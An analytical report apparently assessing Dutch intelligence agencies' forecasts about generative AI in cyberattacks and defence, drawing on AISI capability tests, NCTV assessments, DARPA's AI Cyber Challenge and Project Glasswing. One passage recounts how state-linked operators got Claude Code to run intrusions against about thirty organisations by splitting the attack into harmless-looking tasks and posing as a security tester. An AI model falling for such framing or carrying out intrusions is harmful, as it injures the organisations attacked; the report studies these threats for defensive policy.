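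Some official warnings repeat test results rather than observations of criminals. In June 2026 AFM warned that attacks were becoming more complex, could continue autonomously for longer and were easier to scale. The notes to AFM's English version cite tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced AI models, so the warning is not evidence independent of those tests.

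### How the four properties differ

AIVD and RDI consider four properties transformative. "Complexity and speed" is how difficult an attack someone can carry out, and how quickly. Personalisation is how closely an attack fits a particular victim, and scale is how many victims an attacker can reach with a given set of resources. Autonomy is how much of the work the AI system does without a person.

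Older attacks show that these properties can occur separately. A spammer who sends the same message to a million addresses has scale but no personalisation, while a fraudster who spends a month studying one finance director can tailor the attack to only that person. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread without human help long before generative AI, but they follow fixed instructions and fail on any machine their authors did not prepare them for.

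Attackers used to have to choose between some of these properties because skilled labour was scarce. The fraudster, for example, could not study a thousand finance directors. Generative AI could remove that limit and let attackers combine the properties, which would matter more than any single one. AIVD and RDI nearly make this point with their example of phishing mails that attackers personalise in bulk, but they otherwise discuss the properties one at a time.

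### Complexity and speed

The expectation that criminals would manage attacks that once only states could carry out was bold in September 2024, when AI models were still poor at the hardest technical work. AISI measures such skills with "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025.

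In the first half of 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. It succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level tasks. AISI averaged the results over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview completed more than 85 per cent of the easier "apprentice" tasks, but according to the trade site UC Today, several other leading models scored about the same.

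Such tasks test one skill at a time on systems guaranteed to contain a flaw, whereas an attacker facing a real company does not know whether there is a way in. The results still show that a model can now supply expertise an attacker lacks.

In November 2026, NCTV wrote for the first time in its yearly assessments that attackers were demonstrably using AI in cyberattacks. They use it to search for unknown vulnerabilities and to write and refine malware. More attackers exploit vulnerabilities, and sooner after discovery. Marc Kuipers, who heads NCTV, said in a statement published by Blik op Nieuws that even amateurs can carry out a cyberattack with AI.

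Amateurs have sources of help other than AI. The Dutch police and public prosecutors describe a market in ready-made attack services, stolen data and technical tools that lets less skilled offenders carry out complex attacks, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Politie en OM*. Separating the effect of AI from that of the market would require examining attacks by unskilled offenders and finding out where each got the expertise. Neither NCTV's summary nor Kuipers's statement contains such an analysis. AI plausibly lowers the skill an attack requires, but the size of the effect is unknown.

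### Personalisation, of messages and of malware

AIVD and RDI expected attackers to tailor attacks automatically, which would make those attacks less predictable. *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*, a later report by AIVD, NCTV and the military intelligence service MIVD (December 2024), explains that a language model can write faultless phishing emails in a language the attacker does not speak. It can also imitate a particular person's style and answer the victim's replies quickly.

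The effect is hard to measure because victims usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a convincing message. Personal details also help attackers without AI. Christa de Pagter, the national public prosecutor for cybercrime, described how criminals combine data from earlier hacks with newly stolen data, then approach victims while posing as their bank. De Pagter did not mention AI. The theft of data on more than six million current and former customers of the telecom company Odido would give a criminal plenty of material for personal messages, which AI could produce faster.

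Some malware uses AI to adapt to the computer it attacks. NCTV describes malware that contacts an AI model during an attack to get new commands or rewrite its own code. The Dutch Cyber Security Council mentions a 2025 case in which a group linked to the Russian state used adaptive malware. HCC reports that AI turned simple, plain-language instructions into attacks aimed at the victims' computers.

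Ordinary malware contains its commands, so security software can recognise them. Malware that queries an AI model can instead contain a plain-language request, such as to find certain documents, and receive commands suited to the machine it has infected. These commands may differ from one machine to the next, which supports AIVD and RDI's expectation that protections based on known patterns could fall short.

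If the malware uses a model on someone else's servers, it has to send messages out of the network, where a defender may notice them, and the model's supplier can cut off the attacker's access. An attacker could avoid the supplier by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, but the malware would still need a connection to it unless the model ran on the victim's own machine. NCTV's summary gives no figures on how common such malware is or how often it succeeds.

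### Scale

AIVD and RDI made a specific prediction about how much damage a single attacker with few resources could do. A year later, NCTV's *Cybersecurity Assessment Netherlands 2025* (2025) made a similar but vaguer claim that generative AI makes it easier to carry out attacks on a larger scale.

The figures on the volume of cybercrime do not isolate the effect of AI. The police and prosecutors estimate that 2.5 million people in the Netherlands fell victim to cybercrime or to online fraud, threats or intimidation in 2025, but many of these offences need no AI. The NCTV's summary describes several large thefts, including the one at Odido and another of nearly 552,000 files from the municipality of Epe, but does not attribute either to AI.

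A rise in attacks could also come from more attackers, each doing as much as before. MIVD observed in its annual report, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), that a growing number of different Russian groups are carrying out cyber operations. AIVD and RDI's prediction is about what one attacker can do, and the best evidence for that comes from cases in which AI took over human work.

### Autonomy in real attacks

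The AIVD and RDI counted both *taakdeductie* (task deduction) and *task diversity* as part of autonomy. Task deduction is splitting an assignment into subtasks, while task diversity is the ability of one system to do different kinds of task, such as producing text, photographs and video at the same time. The agencies expected systems to combine the two eventually, and warned that a system strong in both would be more likely to behave in unexpected and unwanted ways.

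AIVD and RDI wrote this warning for organisations that use AI, but attackers can benefit from the same combination of task deduction and task diversity. To rob the accountancy office from the earlier example, a system has to plan a break-in, read a manual, write a program, interpret an error message and recognise which of the stolen files are valuable. Task deduction lets the system work out these steps, and task diversity lets it carry them all out. For this attack, it needs to handle different kinds of work rather than the different media that AIVD and RDI gave as examples, since it would have little use for video.

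The most detailed public account of such an attack is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). It describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code programming agent against about thirty organisations worldwide and got into a small number of them. People chose the targets, and the agent then explored networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people were needed for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

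The operators got around Claude's safeguards partly by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and partly by pretending to work for a security company that was testing defences. In December 2024, the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV had already described splitting assignments as a successful way around safeguards.

If Anthropic's percentages are right and reflect hours of work, a team that does only 10 to 20 per cent of the work itself could run five to ten times as many operations with the same people. That is an upper estimate, because the people also had to check Claude's output, which sometimes included passwords that did not work or public information presented as a secret discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

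Security researchers had other doubts. Anthropic did not publish its evidence for the link to China, or the technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that would let other companies look for the same intruders. A percentage of "work" is also hard to interpret without knowing how the company counted it. Anthropic could see the conversations with its model, so it was well placed to describe what the agent did. But it also sells AI for defence and had a commercial interest in presenting AI as powerful.

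The case is strong evidence that an agent can carry out much of a real intrusion, but weaker evidence for the lone attacker with few resources that AIVD and RDI describe, because this group apparently had a state behind it. The Cyber Security Council, almost certainly referring to the same campaign, wrote that the group used autonomous AI to attack dozens of organisations. Its brief description omits the decisions humans made and how few of the attacks succeeded.

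MIVD's finding on Russia is more cautious. It wrote in April 2026 that Russian groups can attack at a high pace, and that one reason is that they can partly automate their attacks, "ook" (also) with AI. AI is therefore one means of automation among others. MIVD gives no figures or examples of AI use. In the same chapter, it describes LAUNDRY BEAR, a Russian group that stole contact details of Dutch police employees, but doesn't connect that theft to AI.

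NCTV goes further than MIVD and finds that attackers use AI in every phase of an attack, mostly in a supporting role. This does not mean that AI carries out whole attacks, since one group may use it to select targets and another to sort stolen files. NCTV describes fully autonomous attacks as something that may still come. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, likewise reports that researchers found AI identifying flaws, generating commands and carrying out parts of intrusions.

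### Autonomy in the laboratory

AISI built simulated company networks to test whether a model could complete a long attack by itself. The attack on one of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across several machines and parts of the network, and ends with control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The technology site The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in its first test. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

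AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, which was the first model to complete AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower".

| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

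With only ten attempts, a difference between three and six successes could be chance. Completing a network that no earlier model had completed is stronger evidence of progress.

The first version of Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in ten attempts, and 96 of those came from its three complete attempts. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than the average for Opus 4.6, so they failed at about the point where the older model usually did.

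Models with similar scores on single tasks can differ greatly on a long attack, partly because the chance of failure accumulates with each step. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *q*, independently of the others, and cannot retry a failed step, it completes all 32 steps with probability *q*³². At 90 per cent per step, it finishes about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 96 per cent it finishes 27 per cent, and at 98 per cent more than half. Real models can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but a small gain in reliability can still turn an agent that almost never finishes into one that often does.

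Results also kept improving as the token budget grew, up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. An attacker who pays for more computing might therefore do better than the results in the table.

On the other hand, AISI made the task easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, so it did not have to get past a login device like the accountancy office's, and nobody was defending the network. In a real company, a failed step might set off an alarm, and an analyst could cut the connection long before step 32. The tests show that a leading model can take over a small network that nobody is watching. Many small organisations have networks like that, but a bank with a good security operations centre does not.

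Sceptics dispute whether Mythos Preview deserved its reputation. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it set up an initiative of more than 100 million dollars to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 was equally good on a range of cyber tests. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, improved only modestly on such tests in June 2026. If the sceptics are right, Anthropic's model was less exceptional, but that hardly reassures defenders, because it means two companies had independently reached about the same level.

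### Faster versions of known attacks

Many experts believe that AI mostly speeds up existing attacks. The Dutch police and prosecutors write that AI does not fundamentally change cybercrime, and Kapellmann Zafra made the same point in a talk that van der Beek reported. Anthropic's account of the Chinese campaign fits this view, because the agent relied mainly on ordinary, freely available security tools.

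AIVD itself held a similar view three months after the brochure. In December 2024, AIVD, MIVD and NCTV wrote that the influence of AI on cyberattacks was "niet duidelijk zichtbaar" (not clearly visible), although AI could play a facilitating role. They expected it to strengthen existing threats. In the brochure, AIVD and RDI had written that generative AI introduces new types of threat and requires fundamental changes in defence. The two publications are compatible if the brochure was about the future and the later analysis about the present, but anyone who read only the brochure could easily have thought that the change was already under way.

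By November 2026, the NCTV considered the use of AI in attacks demonstrable, so the earlier description was out of date. The objection still partly applies to the claim about new *types* of threat. Malware that requests commands from a model is the best candidate for a new type. Most of the other documented uses are familiar work done faster or by more people.

The forecast about defenders can hold even if AI creates no new kinds of attack, because making a known attack faster and cheaper can change who becomes a victim. To use invented figures, suppose a criminal has a 2 per cent chance of extorting 20,000 euros from a small company, an average return of 400 euros per attempt. If preparing the attempt takes skilled labour worth 800 euros, the criminal will leave the company alone. If AI reduces that cost to 50 euros, the attempt becomes profitable with the same technique and the same chance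 of success. Small organisations that were previously unprofitable to attack could therefore become targets.

Seven Dutch bodies, including AIVD and NCTV, took a similar position in their joint statement of September 2026. According to NCSC-NL's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats*, attackers mainly use AI to automate their techniques, speed them up or make them more efficient. The seven bodies nevertheless expected attacks to become more frequent, larger and more complex. They also said that attackers do not need frontier models, the most capable of their time, because existing, easily accessible ones are good enough.

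This limits what restrictions on the best models can achieve. Even if Anthropic refuses to sell Mythos to criminals, they can keep using open-weight models they have already downloaded. The completion of a 32-step attack in the British tests shows what the strongest systems can do, but much of the harm in the Netherlands may come from weaker models that help with a phishing email or a short piece of malware.

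## Whether existing defences fall short and what a new approach would be

AIVD and RDI also conclude from attackers' gains that current approaches to cybersecurity are inadequate, but they say little about the new approach they call for. The quadrant and regular risk analyses help an organisation decide what to worry about, but they don't stop an intruder. Beyond that, AIVD and RDI ask only for extra expertise and money, which are useful under any approach.

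AIVD and RDI expect fundamental changes in defence but do not name any. They come closest to identifying a fault when they write that existing approaches often do not yet assume attacks with a larger impact. In response, a municipality that has only practised for one infected laptop could practise for losing every system at once. But this is ordinary emergency planning, and NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2025* (2025) already includes incident preparation among the basic principles of security.

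### Three meanings of "new approach"

A new approach could mean new tools. The accountancy office with the faulty login device would then need, for example, an AI agent to watch its logs at night. It could also mean carrying out known measures much faster. The office would keep its patches, backups and login codes, but install each patch the same evening instead of within the month. Or it could mean moving responsibility to the partners who own the office. They would decide how much risk to accept, pay for the protection and answer for the result, instead of leaving all of that to whoever looks after the computers.

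Only the need for new tools is a direct reason to use generative AI, and even new tools do not have to include it. In December 2026, for example, the NCSC urged organisations to switch to encryption that future quantum computers cannot break, according to ANP.

The report's wording best supports new tools, because AIVD and RDI doubt that traditional security systems can cope. Janssen's slides also support this reading. Janssen announced the end of updates, suggested that other security methods had the same problem, and wrote that standards, education and protocols need to change. The brochure does not mention boards or directors, but Dutch authorities have since mostly asked for speed and for responsible boards.

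### The race between exploit and patch

Speed matters most in patching, because a new patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. An organisation is exposed from the time attackers have a working exploit until it installs the patch. If AI helps attackers develop the exploit sooner, an organisation that patches at its usual pace is exposed for longer.

NCTV's finding that the time from discovery to abuse fell from days to a few hours comes from its statement on the 2026 assessment, published by Blik op Nieuws. In the statement, NCTV does not name a dataset or specify which vulnerabilities the finding covers. In the assessment's summary, it writes only that attackers exploit vulnerabilities ever faster. AFM made a similar claim in June 2026, citing in a footnote a page by Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter.

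According to CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026), the security company Rapid7 found that the median time for a published vulnerability to reach the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days. The mean time to exploitation, a separate measure, fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days. Rapid7 also counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

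These figures are in days, not hours. NCTV may have had the fastest cases in mind, and it counts from discovery, while Rapid7 counts from publication. A vulnerability also reaches the American list only after someone has noticed the abuse. In addition, the figures are for 2025, before the strongest models of 2026 existed. The trend towards faster exploitation is therefore well supported, but "a few hours" is probably not typical. Defenders still have to plan for the fast cases, since they cannot know in advance which vulnerabilities will be exploited quickly.

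Suppose the maker of the accountancy office's login device releases the patch at noon on a Monday. The table shows how long the office is exposed under three routines, first with an exploit that takes five days to write and then with one that takes five hours.

| Patch installed | Exposure if the exploit takes 5 days | Exposure if the exploit takes 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | 600 hours | 715 hours |
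| After 48 hours | None | 43 hours |
| After 4 hours | None | None |

The faster exploit makes the biggest difference to an office that patches after 48 hours, which used to be safe but is now exposed from five o'clock on Monday until noon on Wednesday. An office that patches monthly was already exposed for 25 days, and the faster exploit adds less than five days.

An exposed device is broken into only if an attacker tries it before it is patched. If attempts come at random, on average once every ten days, the chance of an attempt during those 43 hours is about 16 per cent. With monthly patching the chance is about 95 per cent, and it was already 92 per cent when the exploit took five days. Moving from monthly patching to patching within 48 hours can therefore remove most of the office's risk, though no longer all of it.

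None of the three routines requires generative AI. Monthly patching requires a schedule, and patching within 48 hours requires someone available at weekends. The office would have to let the device install updates automatically to patch within four hours, but ordinary software has been able to do that for many years.

However, a patch can itself cause damage. NCTV describes how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike took Windows systems offline around the world in July 2024. The Rijnstate hospital in Arnhem had to cancel planned care after an update left staff unable to enter data in patient records. A hospital has good reason to try a patch on a few machines first, and four hours leaves little time for that. The accountancy office has less to lose from a bad update, since a morning without remote login would do far less harm than the theft of its clients' files. Generative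 AI could help by working out what a patch changes and which tests it needs. It could also draft patches for in-house software that no supplier maintains.

Many organisations are far from the four-hour routine. In a Dutch survey on ccinfo.nl, just over 45.5 per cent of organisations took days, weeks or months to install patches, while 21.5 per cent took hours. The time varied for another 20.8 per cent. The rest had stopped patching some systems or did not know. Many Dutch organisations could therefore still become much safer by automating patching, which they already do.

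### Where faster patching does not help

The Dutch central bank warned on 24 November 2026 that AI helps criminals find and abuse software flaws, sometimes before the developer has a fix (Mekenkamp and Van Swaaij, 2026, *Nederlandsche Bank waarschuwt*). In the Netherlands in 2025, attackers used one of several vulnerabilities in Citrix software well before its public disclosure, the NCSC found. Intruders also entered the public prosecution service's systems through a Citrix vulnerability. The service disconnected everything from the internet and fell back on emergency procedures, and lawyers complained that they could not do their work properly.

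Other intruders don't need a software flaw. Those who stole files from the municipality of Epe used a "ClickFix" attack, in which a fake error message or security check persuades someone to run a harmful command on their own computer. A patch installed within four hours would not have stopped the employee from running that command.

In both situations, the defender has to detect the intruder and limit the damage. For this, AFM recommends logging, separating systems from each other and keeping reliable backups, which are all old measures. Whether generative AI greatly improves detection is a separate question from patching. If it does, that is a stronger argument for new tools than patching is.

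### The case for basic measures

The main objection to AIVD and RDI's conclusion is that organisations should first take the basic security measures they already know they should take. NCTV argued in 2025 that a more complex threat does not automatically require a more complex defence. Many incidents came from poor "digitale basishygiëne" (basic digital hygiene), and basic measures still stopped a large share of attacks. NCTV therefore advised the average organisation not to fixate on the complex threat.

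Figures on ransomware, malware that locks an organisation's files until it pays, support this. The NCTV counted at least 121 ransomware incidents in the Netherlands in 2024, down from at least 147 in 2023. The criminals used no new techniques to deploy the ransomware, and most often got in through software vulnerabilities and hijacked accounts. Patching fixes the vulnerabilities, and multi-factor authentication makes accounts much harder to hijack.

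The figures are from 2024, though, when models were much weaker, so they cannot show that basic measures are still enough. NCTV's claim also covers only a large share of attacks. An intelligence service may care most about the rest, which include those by patient, well-funded states. NCTV's assessment and the 2024 brochure can both be right if the average organisation needs basic measures and a ministry needs more.

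AI models were far stronger by September 2026, but AIVD still put basic measures first. That month it signed a joint statement with NCTV, NCSC, MIVD, the public prosecution service, the police and CIO Rijk, the office responsible for central government's information policy. The signatories ask leaders to take three actions, and NCSC lists getting the basics in order first. Matthijs van Amelsfort, the head of NCSC, said that AI makes basic measures more important than ever.

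The seven bodies ask for more awareness and a different kind of leadership, and write that the most important step is "not primarily a technical one". Senior leaders should make cybersecurity a priority, provide the resources and give their experts room to work. The approach is new in the responsibility it gives these leaders. The advice to ask whether the level of security is still appropriate resembles the regular risk analysis in the 2024 brochure, except that the question is now for the board.

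AFM's advice of June 2026 is the best guide to how the measures fit together, partly because AFM cites the brochure and still gives a conventional list. It advises financial firms to install security updates faster, make sure they can see what happens on their systems and act quickly, explore the use of AI, and keep strengthening baseline security. AFM adds that firms do not immediately need advanced solutions to spot anomalies, and that baseline measures make the difference when attacks become faster and easier. It is cautious about AI but tells firms not to wait with critical updates.

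Some of the evidence for basic measures is weaker than it looks. ABN AMRO's *Mkb niet klaar voor nieuwe digitale risico's* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of small and medium-sized firms faced a cyberattack in the past year, down from 72 per cent a year earlier, and includes a comment that investment in basic hygiene has a real effect. But the survey counted firms that faced an attack, while hygiene mainly reduces the chance that an attack succeeds.

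Comparing large firms with all firms is a poor test of whether protective measures work, because large firms are more attractive targets and probably notice more of their incidents. CBS (2026), the Dutch statistics office, found that 86 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees took ten or more of the twelve measures it asked about. Yet about three-quarters of the large firms in ABN AMRO's survey had an incident, and three in ten suffered damage, compared with two in ten of all firms. Comparing similar firms that face similar attacks would give better evidence.

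### Whether people can carry out the basics in time

Supporters of defensive AI can accept all this and reply that there are too few people to do the basic work, and that they work too slowly. An exploit that is ready five hours after a patch is released may arrive late on a Friday night, when small organisations have nobody on duty to read the warning, find the affected machines and install the patch.

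On 23 June 2026, the defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, acknowledged a structural shortage of cyber specialists and said she expected demand to grow in both government and business (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een nader schriftelijk overleg*, 2026). The armed forces, the intelligence services and other public bodies compete for staff in the same limited labour market. However, the minister wrote that there had so far been enough opportunities to attract talent, and she saw no reason to look into a law obliging specialists to work for the state. She would not disclose how many of the defence ministry's cyber posts were vacant.

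The armed forces can offer unusual work and call on reservists, but a firm of eight people cannot. Only 13 per cent of firms with two to ten workers took ten or more of CBS's twelve security measures. A small firm may need fewer measures, but the gap with large firms is too wide for that alone to explain it.

The shortage is not the only obstacle. NCTV attributes the poor state of Dutch resilience to a lack of ownership, direction from management, money and capacity. AI could relieve the lack of capacity by doing some of the work, but it cannot make a director take responsibility for an old server that no department wants to pay for, and the AI system is another expense. Government bodies with their own IT departments also fall short. In December 2026 the Court of Audit reported that none of the 23 government registers it had examined met all the security requirements, according to ANP.

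Simpler measures can also save specialists' time. An employee can turn on multi-factor authentication once and leave it on. An IT supplier can install the same patch at a thousand accountancy offices in one night, if its own systems are secure. The case for generative AI is stronger for tasks these measures can't do, such as judging whether a strange login at three in the morning is an intruder or one of the firm's partners in a hotel.

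When the joint statement came out, Esther van Beurden, the deputy head of NCTV, went further than it did. In NPO Radio 1's *Veiligheidsdiensten waarschuwen voor cyberaanvallen door AI*, Van Beurden called defensive AI an opportunity "die we niet kunnen missen" (that we cannot miss), because attackers would otherwise have an enormous advantage. This comes close to saying that defenders need AI. Van Beurden also said that organisations should weigh its use very carefully, but did not say which tasks it should do.

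### What the Dutch state has done

No Dutch measure yet obliges organisations in general to defend themselves with AI. The most important measure is the Cyberbeveiligingswet (Cybersecurity Act), the Dutch version of the European NIS2 directive, which came into force on 15 August 2026. Organisations under the act have a duty of care, which means they must analyse their risks and take proportionate measures, as NIS2 requires. The act also makes their directors responsible for managing the risks. Digiweerbaar's *Strategische dreigingsanalyse week 16* (2026) put the number of organisations covered at more than 8,000.

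The act therefore makes the brochure's advice about risk analysis mandatory for these organisations. RDI is one of the supervisors, and its sectors include digital infrastructure. The act does not specify which technology is appropriate, and what counts as appropriate can change. Monthly patching of a login device may have been defensible when exploits took weeks to appear, but an inspector could reasonably object to it now. If AI monitoring became cheap, reliable and common, an inspector might one day ask why a large internet provider did not use it. RDI would then help decide whether the law requires the defensive use of AI that its own report called inevitable.

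The accountancy office probably falls outside the act, as many small firms do. NCTV notes that small and medium-sized firms have fewer legal obligations and receive less government support than large companies that provide essential services. The firms with the fewest security measures are therefore often outside the act.

The Cyber Security Council comes closest to asking for new tools. In its March 2026 advice on the Dutch lack of AI knowledge, the council adds that attackers, often states, hold most of the expertise. According to Security Management, it wants the cabinet to adjust its policy and budget and to support a "Grand Challenge", a competition in which teams of researchers and companies would develop defences, possibly together with Germany and France. The council hopes the results will include better ways to recover from attacks. The proposal would not require organisations to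 use the tools developed.

The council's next advice, in late November 2026, is about citizens and relies on simpler measures. Nieuws.nl's *CSR* reports fourteen recommendations, including automatic blocking of phishing links and faster removal of malicious .nl domain names. Council member Eppo van Nispen tot Sevenaer argued that AI has made fake websites and messages so convincing that nobody can expect people to check every link themselves. On this view, attackers' use of AI is a reason to move responsibility from individuals to companies and the state, but defenders don't need to use AI themselves.

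On 6 November 2026, the cabinet presented an action programme for digital resilience alongside the NCTV's assessment. The cabinet promises closer cooperation between government and companies during incidents, help for smaller firms to prepare, and a "digitale wasstraat" (digital car wash), where organisations can have their systems checked for vulnerabilities and fix them. An AI model could do part of the checking, but ordinary scanning software can already find many known vulnerabilities, and the benefit depends on organisations fixing what is found.

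The cabinet published its general vision on AI the same day. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026) describes plans to help businesses and government adopt AI faster and to remove obstacles for small firms. The cabinet is also looking into a Dutch AI safety institute that could help recognise new risks in time. The vision encourages the use of AI in general but does not single out cyber defence.

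The armed forces are a partial exception. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius wrote that the defence ministry is building the capacity to develop its own "counter-AI" measures, which it considers necessary against an enemy that uses AI. Such measures need not contain generative AI. The minister said the most important thing other organisations could do at that moment was to have the basics in order.

In a parliamentary debate on 11 November 2026, D66 member Ouafa Oualhadj pressed the government on the cyber resilience of companies. According to Reijner (2026), in *Cyberdreiging neemt volgens NCTV toe, minister houdt vast aan aanpak*, the responsible minister, Herbert, kept to the existing approach but agreed, after some insistence, to talk to companies and stress the urgency to them.

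## What defenders do with generative AI and how well it works

AIVD and RDI name defensive uses ranging from examining network traffic to responding automatically. They do not list searching for vulnerabilities, which by December 2026 had produced some of the most detailed public results of any defensive use.

### How a model does each task

A network carries too much traffic for a language model to read it all. At the accountancy office, ordinary software would first reduce a night's traffic to records of which machine contacted which, when, and how much data moved. The model would then receive the records around an unusual event and a description of the network, and look for an explanation. If the file server sent forty gigabytes to a foreign address at three in the morning, the model might check whether the office's backup supplier uses that address.

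To detect an attack, a generative model combines traces from several systems. After an alarm about a strange login, it can look up whose account it was, where that person usually logs in and what the account did next, then write a verdict with reasons for an analyst. An older machine-learning system can flag the login as unusual, but a generative model can also read an email that may explain it, such as one in which the account holder told the helpdesk about a trip to Lisbon.

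Threat information arrives in many forms, such as a written NCSC description of a new break-in method or a supplier's spreadsheet of hostile network addresses. A model can extract the addresses, file names and methods from both and write a search for the office's log software to run. The search returns real log lines, so an analyst can check the result.

Prediction often means ranking, such as estimating which of fifty unpatched machines an attacker would try first. When used for response, the model selects a measure, such as locking an account, and either proposes it or carries it out, depending on what it is authorized to do.

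A model finds vulnerabilities by reading program code and following data through it. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Vulnerability Scanner in Enterprise Beta* (2026) describes a commercial scanner, Claude Security, that traces data from file to file, examines how parts of a program interact in unusual circumstances, and tries to refute its own findings before showing them to an analyst. Older scanners instead compare code with a catalogue of known mistakes.

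In the office's login device, a model would trace a request from the network to the password check and find that a request without a password field skips the check. It would then send such a request to a test copy of the device, and if the copy granted access, that would confirm the flaw. To repair it, the model would change the code, check that the same request now failed, and test that ordinary logins still worked.

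### A competition without human help

DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, explains that teams had to build systems that used language models to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help in real open-source projects written in C and Java. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in these projects. Teams earned points for finding a vulnerability, proving that it existed and patching it correctly, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Speed and accuracy also counted.

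DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 known vulnerabilities. Together the teams found 54 of them (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. DARPA's results page instead gives rates of 86 and 68 per cent, which fit a total of 63, the number of challenges in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. On either count, the teams patched about four in five of the flaws they found. At the semi-final a year earlier, teams had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent.

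DARPA calculated an average cost of about $152 per successful task, but a task could be as small as proving that one flaw existed. The finalists spent $359,000 on computing in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. Several teams worked on the same flaws, so a single good system would cost less to run. Neither figure includes the salaries of the engineers who built the systems.

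The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11 of them, all in Java projects, but for none of the six in C. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found another 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026 in a follow-up with extra prize money.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure critical software, with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. The partners would use Claude Mythos Preview, a model not on public sale. Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, saw the project as a chance to remove vulnerabilities before attackers could find them with a later model, according to IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic's AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026).

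About 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities within about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with the help of Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The comparison is useful because the company and product are the same, but Mozilla's engineers may also have searched harder or become better at using the tools.

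Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security researchers, mostly from six independent firms, then checked 1,752 of the ones rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real, but that only 1,094 were serious.

By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that the project's partners found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects had found another 5,500. The partner figure comes from a survey of only some partners, so the real total is probably higher. The survey does not show how many of the flaws the partners had repaired.

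### Compared with older methods

Before generative AI, one of the most productive automatic ways to find flaws was *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs until it crashes. Two of the top three teams in DARPA's final combined language models with such methods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The third, Theori, relied mainly on language models and spent the least per patched vulnerability.

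Fuzzing can miss the login device's flaw because the device doesn't crash when it accepts a request without a password. This is a logic bug, a flaw that makes software break a rule it should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested how well its models find such bugs, using 21 known examples from four open-source projects. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had to work out the broken rule from the code and submit an input that triggered the bug. It found 11 of the 21 by reviewing the code as an agent and none by fuzzing.

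When the researchers told the model which rule the software should follow, code review found 20 bugs and fuzzing found one. An organisation could therefore improve its results by writing down what its software must never do. But the test covered only logic bugs, so it is no reason to give up fuzzing, which finds other flaws using few resources.

Newer models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs by code review, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of the improvement may come from memory, because the newer models recognised many of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one, and Mythos 5.2 found five. The newer models therefore did improve, but the results for all 21 bugs overstate how often a new model would find an unfamiliar one.

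### More flaws than people can repair

All this searching has added many vulnerabilities to the public registers. On 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports another count, which reached 97,664 the next day, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but some of it comes from registers also adding old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

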